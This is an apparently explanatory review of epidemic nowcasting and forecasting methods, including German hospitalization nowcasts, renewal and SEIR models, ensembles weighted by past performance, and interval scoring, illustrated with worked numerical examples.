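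### Eight models in Germany, 2021–22

In November 2021, Germany made the number of COVID-19 hospitalizations per 100,000 people over seven days its main guide for restrictions, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9. The figure was very incomplete when first published. Officials assigned each patient to the day the local health authority registered the positive test, even if the patient entered a hospital much later. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* quotes the official reason for this rule, "a compromise between timeliness and data quality". If a patient's positive test was registered on 1 December, and the patient entered a hospital on the 10th and appeared in the hospital's report on the 12th, the figure for 1 December would rise eleven days later.

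Germany's hospitalization figure for a given day initially included only 50–60% of the hospitalizations eventually recorded. It included about 85% after 14 days, and more than 3% were still missing after 70 days. The initial share was more than 75% in Bremen but less than half in Saxony and Hamburg. Officials nonetheless applied the thresholds to the first published value. At those rates, a first value of 3 meant a final value below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

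Wolffram and colleagues organized a daily comparison of nowcasts from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022 and published their evaluation plan at the start. The participants were six academic groups, Germany's public-health institute (the Robert Koch Institute, or RKI) and the data team of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Each day the models estimated the final figures for that day and each of the previous 28 days, for the whole country and, in most cases, for its 16 states and for age groups. The organizers also averaged the submissions into an ensemble.

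They scored the nowcasts with the weighted interval score, which measures how far a prediction was from the final figure and penalizes wide intervals. Nationally, most models scored about 80% lower than the uncorrected figures, and the best one, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, scored about 90% lower. For the latest four days, which matter most for judging the current trend, the average of all models did best.

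The models were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Too many final figures fell outside the prediction intervals of nearly all the models, and for dates four weeks back, some models' intervals contained only a few of them. The Ilmenau model had the most reliable intervals, followed by a simple multiplication method from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Both based their intervals on the errors of past nowcasts. The others mostly derived theirs from the models' assumptions, which leave out sources of error the modelers didn't anticipate.

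The KIT model's central estimates were not particularly accurate. The model ignored weekday effects, and its estimates tended to be too low on Mondays and too high on Fridays or Saturdays. It scored well because its intervals were wide enough to allow for such errors, and it had the best overall score across the states by a narrow margin. After the study, the group from Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich also began using past errors for its intervals, and its scores improved, though its intervals were still too narrow.

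Most teams also made the mistake of assuming that every report would arrive within about 40 days, so their nowcasts left out later reports and were too low. The intervals for the current day were wide enough to cover this shortfall of a few percent, but those for a day two weeks earlier were much narrower and often missed the final count. The KIT model improved when its developers reran it with an 80-day limit.

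The Ilmenau model had used a limit of 84 days. Unlike the others, it also used case counts, estimating how likely a person with a positive test was to enter a hospital, by age group and delay. The evidence that case counts improved its performance is weaker than the ranking suggests, because the model tended to overestimate the number of reports that would arrive within its limit, which partly made up for those that came later. Wolffram and colleagues then changed the target to count only hospitalizations reported within 40 days and shortened the Ilmenau model's limit to 42. With this target, the Ilmenau model performed much like the others, and the ensemble had a clear lead.

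The original target was the data version of 8 August 2022, which included reports arriving up to 259 days after the first day of the study but only 100 days after the last. A fixed limit on the delay treats all days alike, and modelers do not have to guess how long late reports will keep arriving. It also leaves out patients who entered a hospital long after their test, some of whom may have been there for another reason.

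### When the delays changed

All the models relied on some pattern staying stable, and in several cases in the study it did not. In mid-November 2021, Saxony's hospitals were overwhelmed and their reporting broke down. The first figures suddenly became less complete, so most models' nowcasts were too low just when the hospitals were in the greatest difficulty. The organizers knew about the problem and put a warning on their website.

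In Bremen, by contrast, the nowcasts made up to 11 January 2022 turned out much too high. On 12 and 13 January, Bremen removed a number of hospitalizations from the record, probably because they had been entered wrongly.

After the Easter weekend of 2022, first reports were less complete than usual, and the national nowcast of 19 April was considerably too low. The next day, the Epiforecasts model gave an extremely wide interval for Lower Saxony, probably because its estimates of reporting delays had changed so quickly. This greatly widened the interval of the ensemble that averaged the models. A second ensemble, which took the median of the models, was unaffected.

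Using case counts helped the Ilmenau model handle reporting delays, but it made the nowcasts too high as the Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022. People infected with Omicron were less likely to need hospital care, so the share of cases that led to a hospitalization fell, while the model assumed it was constant. The models that used only hospital data did not produce this overestimate.

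### Three ways to join a nowcast to a forecast

The US Forecast Hub avoided nowcasting by counting cases on the day they were reported, but this made recent trends less clear. Teams that use test or admission dates have to account for incomplete data in recent weeks.

The simplest solution is to drop the newest counts. In the invented example, a forecaster could leave out week 5, correct only week 4, and continue from 9,000 with the growth factor of 9,000 / 8,000. This takes five steps instead of four and gives about 16,200 cases. The holiday would not affect this forecast, because it doesn't use the distorted week. But the forecast would also be about 16,200 if cases had really fallen to 8,000 in week 5. A nowcast with the right reporting share would have detected that fall and given a forecast of about 5,000.

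The second way is to correct the newest weeks first and give the result to a forecasting model. If the model receives only the central estimate of 10,000, its intervals will tend to be too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in that estimate. It is better to run the forecast several times from different plausible values. With 9,000, 10,000 or 11,000 cases in week 5, repeating the growth factor gives about 9,000, 15,200 or 24,500 cases four weeks later. The range is now wider, and it extends further above the central forecast than below it.

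Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle use 39 versions of the estimated recent counts, ordered from low to high. They run each forecasting model on every version and combine the results into one distribution. Putting the low estimates for all the recent weeks into one version and the high ones into another is somewhat arbitrary. But when they shuffled the estimates for one model, its scores hardly changed, because only the newest week needed a large correction.

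A third approach puts the epidemic and the reporting process into one model. *Data-driven prediction of COVID-19 cases in Germany for decision making* does this for daily cases up to March 2021. Its model combines equations for the spread of infection, including a changing infection rate, with weekday patterns and reporting delays. It predicted cases for the following three weeks as a basis for forecasts of intensive-care demand. In principle, a joint model carries uncertainty about the delays into the forecast without an extra step, and knowledge of how epidemics grow can improve the nowcast. De Nicola, Schneble and colleagues (2022) also combine nowcasting and forecasting in *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay*. But Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle note that this study evaluated point predictions, which do not show whether the model estimated uncertainty correctly.

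Joint models are a burden in a collaborative project because every team has to handle old data versions and build its own correction. With a separate nowcast, one group can do this work for everyone. A separate nowcast also makes it easier to measure how much the correction contributes, since the forecasting model can stay the same while the input changes.

Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle ran such a test on SARI admissions at about 70 hospitals from November 2023 to September 2024. First releases contained roughly 75% of the eventual count, and changes were small after three weeks. The test used three forecasting models: a seasonal time-series model, a method based on decision trees and a neural network. Each was run with four versions of the recent data: uncorrected, without the newest week, with nowcasts, and with the final figures, which were not available at the time.

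Forecasts that used nowcasts were generally better than those that used uncorrected data or left out the newest week, especially one or two weeks ahead. The starting point mattered less at longer horizons, and the seasonal model did slightly better three and four weeks ahead when it left out the newest week. Forecasts that used final figures were at most a little better than those that used nowcasts, and for the other two models they were sometimes slightly worse. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle suggest that the uncertainty in the nowcasts widened those two models' forecast intervals, which had been too narrow.

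By that measure, reporting delays accounted for little of the remaining forecast error. This probably holds only where reporting is fairly regular, as it was for these admissions. The researchers had few old data versions by age, so they assumed the same delays for all ages, and the nowcast intervals for individual age groups were too narrow. The test was also retrospective. The researchers used only the data available at each date, but they already knew how the season had gone when they developed the models.

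### The German winter of 2024–25

Schienle describes the German project's real-time test the following winter, in the 2024–25 season. Eight models produced nowcasts and forecasts of visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and of SARI admissions. The project also covered confirmed cases of influenza and RSV, with one forecasting model for each. None of these was a COVID-19 case count, but the teams also had to start from incomplete counts.

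The nowcasts performed well overall. The main exception was in early January, when some models' estimates were too high because of the Christmas break. The Easter error in 2022 was an underestimate, and a holiday can cause either. During the break, fewer reports arrive than usual, so a model based on the normal share of reports gives too low an estimate. Afterwards, late reports from the holiday week make delays look longer than they normally are, which can push estimates too high.

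For example, suppose a model is trained on 15 weeks with 10,000 cases each. In 14 of them the first release contained 7,000 cases, but in the Christmas week there was no release, and all 10,000 arrived late. The average share of cases in the first release is then 98,000 / 150,000, or about 65% instead of 70%. When normal reporting resumes and 7,000 cases come in, the model estimates 10,700, which is 7% too high. The German agency publishes no SARI data between Christmas and New Year, so the nowcasting model in the earlier test left out any week without a first release. This removes the most obvious distortion, but weeks with a partial release can still affect the estimate.

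Most of the forecasting models did better than simple reference forecasts, and their prediction intervals were generally reliable. When Schienle included the forecasts for separate age groups, most of the differences in performance between the models and a forecast that carries the latest level forward were statistically significant. The ensemble was among the best, but unlike in earlier projects, it did not consistently beat the individual models.

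The peak was hard to predict. Many models produced curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For example, they put the turning point for SARI admissions in late January, but it came in mid-February. A similar error had occurred in the retrospective test of the previous winter. In early 2024, the combined forecast indicated that the peak had passed, but a second, higher peak followed. No earlier season in the data had two peaks so close together.

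A better nowcast would not have prevented these errors, because even an accurate count for this week does not show whether cases will rise for another three weeks. Some flattening is also expected when the date of the peak is uncertain. If a peak of 12,000 admissions could come in any of three weeks, with fewer admissions on either side, the average prediction for each of those weeks is below 12,000. This uncertainty does not explain why so many models predicted an earlier decline than the one that occurred.

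## How models turn recent counts into a forecast

To forecast from recent counts, a model has to assume that something will continue as before, such as the count itself, its growth, or the rate at which people infect each other. Types of model differ mainly in this assumption, and they tend to do worst when it is wrong.

### Repeating the latest count

The Forecast Hub's baseline assumes that the count will stay the same apart from random changes. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe how the Hub built it in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The Hub listed each past week-to-week change in a place's count twice, once with its sign reversed. If the past changes were 200, −400, 700, −1,000 and 1,500 cases, the full list would run from −1,500 to 1,500. Adding these changes to a latest count of 10,000 gives a one-week forecast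 with a median of 10,000 and a range of 8,500 to 11,500.

For each additional week, the baseline adds another change from the same list. Rises and falls partly cancel, so the uncertainty after four weeks is only about twice as large as after one week. The Hub replaced any negative quantiles with zero.

The changes are measured in cases, not percentages, and a change from a quiet summer has the same weight as last week's. The intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow for a state entering its first large wave. After the wave, the large changes stay on the list and can make the intervals too wide for a quiet period.

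### Extending the recent trend

An autoregression predicts future counts from a weighted sum of recent ones. McDonald and colleagues used a very simple version to forecast case rates in 306 US hospital regions:

*q*(τ) = α + β₀*Y*(*t*) + β₁*Y*(*t* − 7) + β₂*Y*(*t* − 14)

Here *Y*(*t*) is the average daily number of cases per 100,000 people over the seven days up to day *t*, and *q*(τ) is a quantile of the same average one to three weeks later. If the coefficients for the one-week median are α = 0, β₀ = 1.6, β₁ = −0.6 and β₂ = 0, the forecast for a region with a rate of 20 now and 15 a week ago is 1.6 × 20 − 0.6 × 15 = 23. The rate rose by 5 over the past week and is forecast to rise by another 3 over the next.

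Each quantile has its own coefficients. For the 0.9 quantile, the fitting procedure penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the total penalty is smallest when about 90% of the outcomes lie below the forecast. McDonald and colleagues refitted their model for every forecast date, using the latest 21 days of data from all the regions, which gave them 6,426 examples each time. The short window lets the coefficients change with the epidemic, but every region gets the same coefficients, even where cases are growing much faster than elsewhere. The median forecasts tended to be too low while cases were rising and too high while cases were falling, which McDonald and colleagues describe as typical of all forecasters.

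Other models multiply by a growth factor instead, so any error in the factor compounds, as these forecasts from 10,000 cases show:

| Weekly growth factor | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 12,100 | 13,300 | 14,600 |
| 1.2 | 12,000 | 14,400 | 17,300 | 20,700 |
| 1.3 | 13,000 | 16,900 | 22,000 | 28,600 |
| 1.3, with the excess over 1 halving every week | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,100 | 16,700 |

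After one week, a forecast with a weekly growth factor of 1.3 is 18% higher than one with a factor of 1.1, and after four weeks it is 95% higher. If the count starts at 10,000 and the best estimate of the factor is 1.2, a true factor of 1.1 leaves the four-week count about 6,100 below the forecast, while a true factor of 1.3 puts it about 7,800 above. A forecaster who is unsure about growth therefore needs an interval that extends further above the forecast than below it.

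The last row starts with the same growth as the row above it, but its four-week forecast is 42% lower. How long the growth will last matters as much as how fast it is now, and recent counts provide less evidence about its duration.

Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, tested three statistical models that turn recent counts into a forecast in different ways. All three use the logarithm of the daily count, so the weekly growth factor becomes the difference between today's value and the value seven days earlier. SARIMA, a seasonal autoregressive model, predicts tomorrow's difference by multiplying today's by a coefficient and correcting for recent errors. If the coefficient were 0.9, about half of any unusual growth would be gone after a week. Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook, fits a trend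 of connected straight lines that bends where growth changed, then extends the last line.

The third model, a Gaussian process, specifies how closely the counts on different days resemble each other. Banholzer and colleagues combined a slow trend, a weekday pattern and a short-lived variation. In the version they chose, the short-lived variation has a correlation of 0.61 between days a week apart and only 0.14 between days two weeks apart. A recent surge therefore has little influence on the forecast by the end of the second week, unless the model has attributed it to the slow trend.

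### The renewal equation

Growth models treat cases like any other series of numbers. The renewal equation uses the fact that infected people infect others:

*I*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) × [*w*₁*I*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂*I*(*t* − 2) + *w*₃*I*(*t* − 3) + …]

*I*(*t*) is the expected number of new infections on day *t*, and *R*(*t*) is the reproduction number. The weight *w*₁ is the share of onward infections that happen one day after a person was infected, *w*₂ is the share that happen after two days, and so on. The weights add up to 1.

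Suppose that 30% of onward infections happen after three days, 40% after four and 30% after five. Daily infections rose by 50 a day, from 950 six days ago to 1,200 yesterday. The forecaster first estimates *R* from yesterday's figure. The infections three, four and five days before yesterday numbered 1,050, 1,000 and 950, and their weighted sum is 1,000. Dividing yesterday's 1,200 infections by this sum gives an *R* of 1.2.

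The forecaster then keeps *R* at 1.2. The weighted sum for today is 0.3 × 1,100 + 0.4 × 1,050 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 1,050, so the forecast is 1,260 infections. The same calculation gives 1,320 for tomorrow and 1,380 for the day after. After that, the sum includes the model's forecasts, and any error in *R* starts to compound as in the growth table.

The widely used program EpiEstim estimates *R* over several days to reduce the effect of chance. Banholzer and colleagues obtained the best forecasts with a seven-day window, treating every infection as if it appeared in the case count after the same delay. Another program, EpiNow2, allows for varying delays and weekday effects, and estimates the infections behind the reported cases. Infections from the last few days have hardly begun to appear in the counts, so the newest values of *R* are the least certain.

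The weights are also uncertain. Banholzer and colleagues used an estimate of 4.2 days for the average time between one infection and the next, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 5.3 days. A wrong value distorts *R* but affects the forecast less, because the same weights are used both to estimate *R* and to project cases. The two errors cancel exactly if growth has been steady.

A change in *R* after the forecast date harms the forecast much more. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) describes forecasts from a renewal model submitted to the German and Polish Forecast Hub. When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, the model continued the earlier exponential growth and greatly overpredicted cases. Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing criteria on 11 November, but the model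 did not include information about either change. With the method described in *Learning from the past*, the forecaster can adjust the future transmission rate but must choose the size of the adjustment.

### Compartmental models

A compartmental model also counts the people who can still catch the virus. The common SEIR version divides a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), exposed but not yet infectious (*E*), infectious (*I*) and recovered. The last group's usual symbol is *R*, but here *Z* avoids confusion with the reproduction number. Four equations give the change in each group per day:

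d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*E*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − σ*E*

d*I*/d*t* = σ*E* − γ*I*

d*Z*/d*t* = γ*I*

In these equations, *I* is the number of people currently infectious, not the number of new infections. The transmission rate β combines how often people meet with how easily the virus passes between them. People stay in the exposed group for 1/σ days on average and in the infectious group for 1/γ days. To get a case count, the model multiplies the daily flow into the infectious group, σ*E*, by the share of infections that are reported, usually with a delay.

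The reproduction number is (β/γ) × (*S*/*N*). With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 per day, and 80% of people susceptible, it is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. As people become infected, *S* falls and growth slows. Infections begin to decline when fewer than two thirds of the population are susceptible, so the model can predict a peak before it appears in the counts.

Forecasters usually refit such a model every week. They search for values of β and starting group sizes that reproduce the recent counts, then run the equations forward. Refitting β picks up the combined effect of past changes in behavior, weather and the virus. The forecast assumes that β will stay the same unless the team specifies a change. Over a few weeks with little new immunity, this is almost the same as assuming a constant *R* in the renewal equation. Banholzer and colleagues note that the two kinds of model are equivalent in some forms.

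The date of the predicted peak depends on how many infections go uncounted. Suppose the state above has five million people and reports 80,000 cases over the next four weeks. If it reports half of all infections, 160,000 people are infected in that time and the susceptible share falls from 80% to 76.8%. If it reports one in five, 400,000 are infected and the share falls to 72%. The reproduction number falls to 1.15 with the higher reporting rate and 1.08 with the lower one. Both versions of the model can fit the past counts equally well, because reporting a larger share of fewer infections gives the same number of cases.

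Large models divide people further, by age, place or vaccination. *Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a survey of the models in use that summer, lists two that ran random versions of the SEIR equations for every US county. It also describes hybrids, which estimate quantities such as the transmission rate statistically and put them into an epidemic model. Most of the statistical models were becoming hybrids, so the two types were already hard to separate.

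*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) argues that epidemic models, which build in knowledge of how epidemics work, should help most when the future does not resemble the past, since they can produce patterns that have not occurred before. It also warns that if a detailed model describes the epidemic wrongly, its forecasts may suffer more than those of a flexible statistical model.

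Banholzer and colleagues tested whether this knowledge improved forecasts one and two weeks ahead. They compared EpiEstim and EpiNow2 with the three statistical models for six large US states in the first pandemic year. Each model used the preceding eight weeks of cases. The statistical models were at least as accurate overall and better at identifying weeks in which cases would rise by 25% or more. The Gaussian process had the best scores, partly because it predicted peaks and declines sooner. It probably did so because its short-lived component fades quickly, which helps at a peak even though the model does not account for immunity.

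The comparison used counts as they stood in January 2022, so it did not test the models on incomplete data. It also covered only one year and forecasts up to two weeks ahead, a period in which immunity changes little. It therefore provides little evidence about how the models perform over longer horizons or when a new variant arrives.

### Machine learning

Machine-learning models select from many inputs and can use more complicated relationships among them. *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2023) combines past cases with Google searches for 23 terms and the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness. Its national model is a lasso regression, a linear model with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to zero, which drops inputs that contribute little.

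For states, Ma and colleagues built two models, one with information about influenza-like illness and one without it. For each forecast, they used whichever model had the smaller squared error over the preceding 15 weeks. In a test on data from July 2020 to August 2022, the combined system beat their simpler reference methods. It can switch models when one source becomes misleading, but only after the errors have occurred.

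Neural networks and decision trees can also learn that a rise means different things in different circumstances, but they need examples of those circumstances. A state has about 50 weekly counts in a year but perhaps two or three waves, and neighboring states often have the same wave at the same time, so thousands of rows of data may describe only a handful of separate events. A single decision tree is also limited because it predicts an average of past outcomes from similar weeks. If no growth factor in its training data exceeded 1.5, it cannot predict one of 2.

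### Human judgment

Human forecasters can account for one-off events, such as a lockdown announced the day before. Bosse and colleagues collected human forecasts for Germany and Poland every week from October 2020 to March 2021. Participants used a web page that showed past cases, deaths and tests. The default forecast repeated the latest count, and participants adjusted the median and width of the distribution. The researchers then averaged the participants' values at each quantile level.

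Of the 32 people who took part, 17 described themselves as experts. Most made forecasts only once, and a typical combined forecast came from six people. The combined forecasts beat the models for cases but not for deaths, and their intervals were much too narrow.

People also influence the forecasts of computer models, since researchers choose the equations and often adjust a model when its output looks implausible. Bosse and colleagues avoided such adjustments in their own models to keep the comparison clear. They suggest that future systems could ask people how *R* will change and use a model to calculate the resulting cases. This would use people's knowledge of current events without making them calculate exponential growth.

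### Why deaths are easier to forecast

Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already tested positive, so forecasters can predict deaths partly from known cases. Bosse and colleagues used a convolution model, which multiplies past cases by the share of patients who die and spreads the deaths over the usual delays between case and death.

Suppose 1.5% of reported cases die, with 20% of those deaths occurring one week after the report, 50% after two weeks and 30% after three. The last three weekly case counts were 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. Expected deaths next week are 0.015 × (0.2 × 12,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 8,000) = 147, and the calculation doesn't require a case forecast.

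Next week's cases have a weight of only 20% in the forecast of deaths for the second week. The model predicts 165 deaths if there are 10,000 cases next week and 183 if there are 16,000, so a 60% increase in cases raises predicted deaths by only 11%. Cases that have yet to be reported have 70% of the weight in the forecast for the third week and all of it in the forecast for the fourth.

The real model showed the same pattern. It beat a renewal model that used only past deaths, but its forecasts were less accurate three and four weeks ahead, when it relied more on predicted cases. In the US Hub, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues found that the ensemble's death forecasts scored 33% better than the baseline one week ahead and 47% better four weeks ahead. The ensemble's advantage in forecasting cases shrank at longer horizons.

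The method still depends on a stable link between cases and deaths. If a health department tests fewer people with mild illness, the same number of reported cases will correspond to more deaths.

No data source gives similar early warning of cases. People may search for their symptoms or see a doctor before they test positive, but usually only a few days earlier, and delays in collecting the data can use up that time. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* reports that trends in cases were themselves only marginally ahead of trends in hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. Adding recent cases to a model of admissions did not consistently improve its forecasts.

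### Searches, surveys and medical claims

Many Hub teams nevertheless added other data. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, 12 used demographic data, seven used hospitalizations and seven used data on people's movements. These models differed in so many ways that a ranking cannot show how much any one source contributed.

McDonald and colleagues isolated that contribution by adding one indicator at a time to their autoregression. The current value of the indicator and its values one and two weeks earlier entered the equation in the same way as the case rates. The researchers tested five indicators:

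- the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, from one set of insurance claims;
- the same measure from a different set of claims;
- the share of visits with confirmed COVID-19, also from claims;
- the share of people who knew someone sick in their community, from a survey run with Facebook;
- Google searches for loss of smell or taste.

The forecasts were for every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, at horizons of 7 to 21 days. All the data except the Google series were the versions available on the day of the forecast.

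Every model, including the plain autoregression, beat the baseline on average. The best models improved on the baseline's score by about 20% at short horizons and about 10% at three weeks. Confirmed COVID-19 visits and one of the two symptom measures helped most at short horizons, while the survey helped most at long ones. The other symptom measure added almost nothing, but it helped when the researchers repeated the test with final data, which suggests that its large revisions were the problem.

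The researchers tested whether the indicators improved the forecast only because extra inputs can stabilize the fit. When they replaced the indicators with random noise, the improvement disappeared, so the indicators contained useful information. The gains were smaller and less clear for whole states, where case counts are less noisy.

The indicators helped mainly when cases were flat or falling. When cases rose by at least 25% in a week, four of the five models did worse on average than the plain autoregression. McDonald and colleagues also measured how far each indicator led cases, and found that the lead was clearer when cases were flat or falling than when they were rising. This may explain why the indicators helped so little at the start of a surge.

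The exception was Google searches, which improved the forecasts on average even when cases were rising. But the researchers treated each day's search data as if it had been available immediately, although Google published it at least a week late throughout 2020. They considered the delay avoidable in principle. The test therefore shows how much search data could help if it were published promptly, which a forecaster at the time could not have relied on. On average, about two thirds of the regions also had no search data, and the researchers entered zero for those.

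### Wastewater

Infected people can shed the virus before they feel ill and whether or not they get tested, so wastewater data remained useful when testing declined. CDC notes that some teams in the current Hub use these data alongside hospital admissions.

Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, tested 11 models on data from March 2022 to September 2024. The models forecast CDC's wastewater viral activity level, not cases or admissions. This index rises steeply with the amount of virus, from 2.7 when the measurement is one standard deviation above its baseline to 7.4 when it is two above. Each week for 133 weeks, the researchers fitted the models to the latest ten weeks of data and forecast the next four weeks for the nation and four regions.

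An autoregressive model and a smooth curve were among the best models for national forecasts one and two weeks ahead. The best forecasts three and four weeks ahead came from averaging models that describe the epidemic as one or two overlapping waves, each of which grows and then levels off. The leading average's 95% intervals contained 91% of the observed national values one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead. Weighting the models equally worked better than weighting them by how well they fitted the recent data.

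That average had about 46% less error one week ahead than a straight line through the last ten weeks, and about 40% less at the longer horizons. A straight line is easy to beat because it may not pass near the latest value, and the study did not include a forecast that just repeats that value. The study took all its data from a single release in October 2024, so any revisions were already in the series.

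The study does not test whether wastewater data improve forecasts of cases or admissions. Alhassan and colleagues cite an analysis of 189 treatment plants in which wastewater levels led hospital admissions by 2 to 12 days. A 12-day lead would be valuable, but a two-day lead would add little to a weekly forecast, especially since collecting and publishing the data takes time. The relationship also varies by variant and location. In northeastern cities with older sewers, for example, rainwater mixes with sewage and can lower the measured level while infections stay the same.

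### Combining the models

The Hub combined the teams' forecasts separately at each quantile level. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Quantile 0.025 | Median | Quantile 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 11,000 | 13,500 |
| B | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| C | 9,500 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| D | 8,500 | 11,500 | 15,000 |
| E | 12,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Mean ensemble | 9,400 | 12,900 | 20,400 |
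| Median ensemble | 9,000 | 11,500 | 15,000 |

The median ensemble takes the middle value in each column, so its interval runs from model A's lower end to model D's upper end. Model E raises the upper end of the mean ensemble by thousands of cases, but the median ensemble would not change even if model E's upper end were a million.

Ray and colleagues explain that teams sometimes submitted extreme forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, a batch of deaths reported late in Ohio led some models to predict far too many deaths. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median of the teams' forecasts in July 2020. The European Hub made the same change a year later, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*.

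But model E might be right. In July 2021, only one model in the US Hub predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. A median gives a lone forecast like that very little influence. Ray and colleagues considered removing outliers before combining the forecasts, but they could not easily distinguish a faulty forecast from an early warning.

Combining forecasts from several models reduces error because some of their mistakes cancel. If the errors of *M* models each have a standard deviation of *s*, and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the error of their average has a standard deviation of *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*). For ten models with *s* = 2,000 cases, this is about 630 cases if the errors are uncorrelated and about 1,480 if *r* = 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't reduce it below about 1,410. The formula applies to the mean, but taking the median doesn't remove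 errors that all the models share either.

Many case models used the same counts and assumed that recent behavior would continue. If behavior then changed, their forecasts were wrong in the same direction, and combining them could not remove the error. CDC gives two similar examples of shared problems, an assumption about how easily the virus spreads and a dataset that leaves out certain populations. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless they reached the same result from different information.

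Combining quantiles can also hide disagreement between models. If one model's interval is 8,000 to 10,000 cases and another's is 16,000 to 20,000, averaging the endpoints gives 12,000 to 15,000, which lies outside both intervals. The alternative is to mix the two distributions, as if choosing a model at random and then drawing a count from it, which would give an interval of about 8,000 to 20,000. Ray and colleagues note that this mixture shows the disagreement but is more sensitive to extreme forecasts.

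A model can improve an ensemble without being especially accurate itself. The organizers of the German and Polish Hub left out the convolution model for deaths because they thought it was too similar to the renewal model. Bosse and colleagues later calculated that including it would have improved the median ensemble at every horizon, even though the convolution model scored worse than the ensemble. The convolution model's errors tended to differ in direction or size from those of the other models.

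An ensemble is not always best. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that, in early forecasts, the ensemble did well but was not clearly better than the individual models. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* found two models that consistently beat the ensemble.

### Weighting models by past performance

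It seems natural to give more weight to models with better records. Ray and colleagues compared "trained" ensembles, which do this, with "untrained" ones that treat all models equally. They scored each model over the previous 12 weeks by its relative WIS, which is its weighted interval score relative to the baseline's. They kept the ten best models and gave model *m* a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative WIS of *m*).

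The number θ controls how strongly the weights favor models with better (lower) scores. If θ is zero, all models have equal weight. If θ is 5, three models with relative scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 have weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each week, the researchers chose the θ that would have given the best ensemble over the training period. The ensemble then uses a weighted median, which is the value at which the models' combined weight reaches half. In the example above, the first model has more than half the weight, so it essentially determines the ensemble.

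Ray and colleagues developed their trained ensembles using forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, and in that period the ensembles did better than an untrained median for both cases and deaths. They then tested the same methods, unchanged, on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. The trained ensembles were still better for deaths, but for cases they were worse than the untrained median, by an average of about 2,000 score points with a weighted mean and 2,400 with a weighted median.

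Past scores were a useful guide for deaths, because the best models stayed good for long periods, but the ranking of case models changed too quickly. LNQ-ens1, a strong case model with a large weight in the trained ensemble, stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, and the ensemble shifted weight to Karlen-pypm. That model, which according to Reich and colleagues used current data on variants, captured the start of the Delta wave and had by far the best score in July. It kept predicting growth as the wave ended, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which was among the few models to capture the start of the Omicron wave but overshot near the peak.

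Weights based on past scores respond late because a three-week forecast can't be scored until three weeks have passed, and by then the wave may be close to its peak. The trained ensemble therefore gave more weight to models that had scored well just as those models began to fail. Training made the ensemble overshoot peaks more for cases but less for deaths.

Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week after the outcomes were known, to see how much weighting could have improved the forecasts. Ensembles using these weights were considerably better for cases, but the best weights changed so much from week to week that one week's were a poor guide to the next.

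Limiting every model to a weight of 20% or 30% greatly improved the trained case forecasts, mainly around peaks. The researchers found this after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the test with fixed methods. The Hub had adopted a trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021 and added a 30% limit in January 2022. In Europe, trained ensembles did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left many countries with few forecasts to combine.

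Influenza forecasts have since given a similar result. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained ensembles on hospital admissions in three US seasons. The ensembles were weighted means and medians with training periods of two, four or six weeks, and each model's weight was capped at 30%. At least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median in every season, both nationally and for the states, but the best ensemble kept changing. For national admissions, where lower scores are better, the mean with a four-week training period scored 18% better than the untrained median in 2024–25, but in 2022–23 its score was three and a half times the median's.

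Frutos and colleagues still prefer the untrained median for influenza because no one could have known before the season which method would perform best. CDC also uses a median of all submitted models for its COVID-19 forecasts.

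## How forecasts are scored, and against which data

Ranking models or weighting them by past performance requires a score. The score depends on the formula and on which case count the evaluator treats as true, and either choice can change which model ranks first.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of later figures that fell inside a model's prediction intervals. If a model issues 95% intervals for 50 states and 43 of the counts fall inside, its coverage for that week is 86%. One week of low coverage proves little, because a new wave can push many states' counts out of their intervals at once. Reich and colleagues therefore looked for several bad weeks in a row, in more than one wave. They also warn against judging forecasters only by weeks in which something unlikely happened, since someone who predicted a surge every week would do well in such a test.

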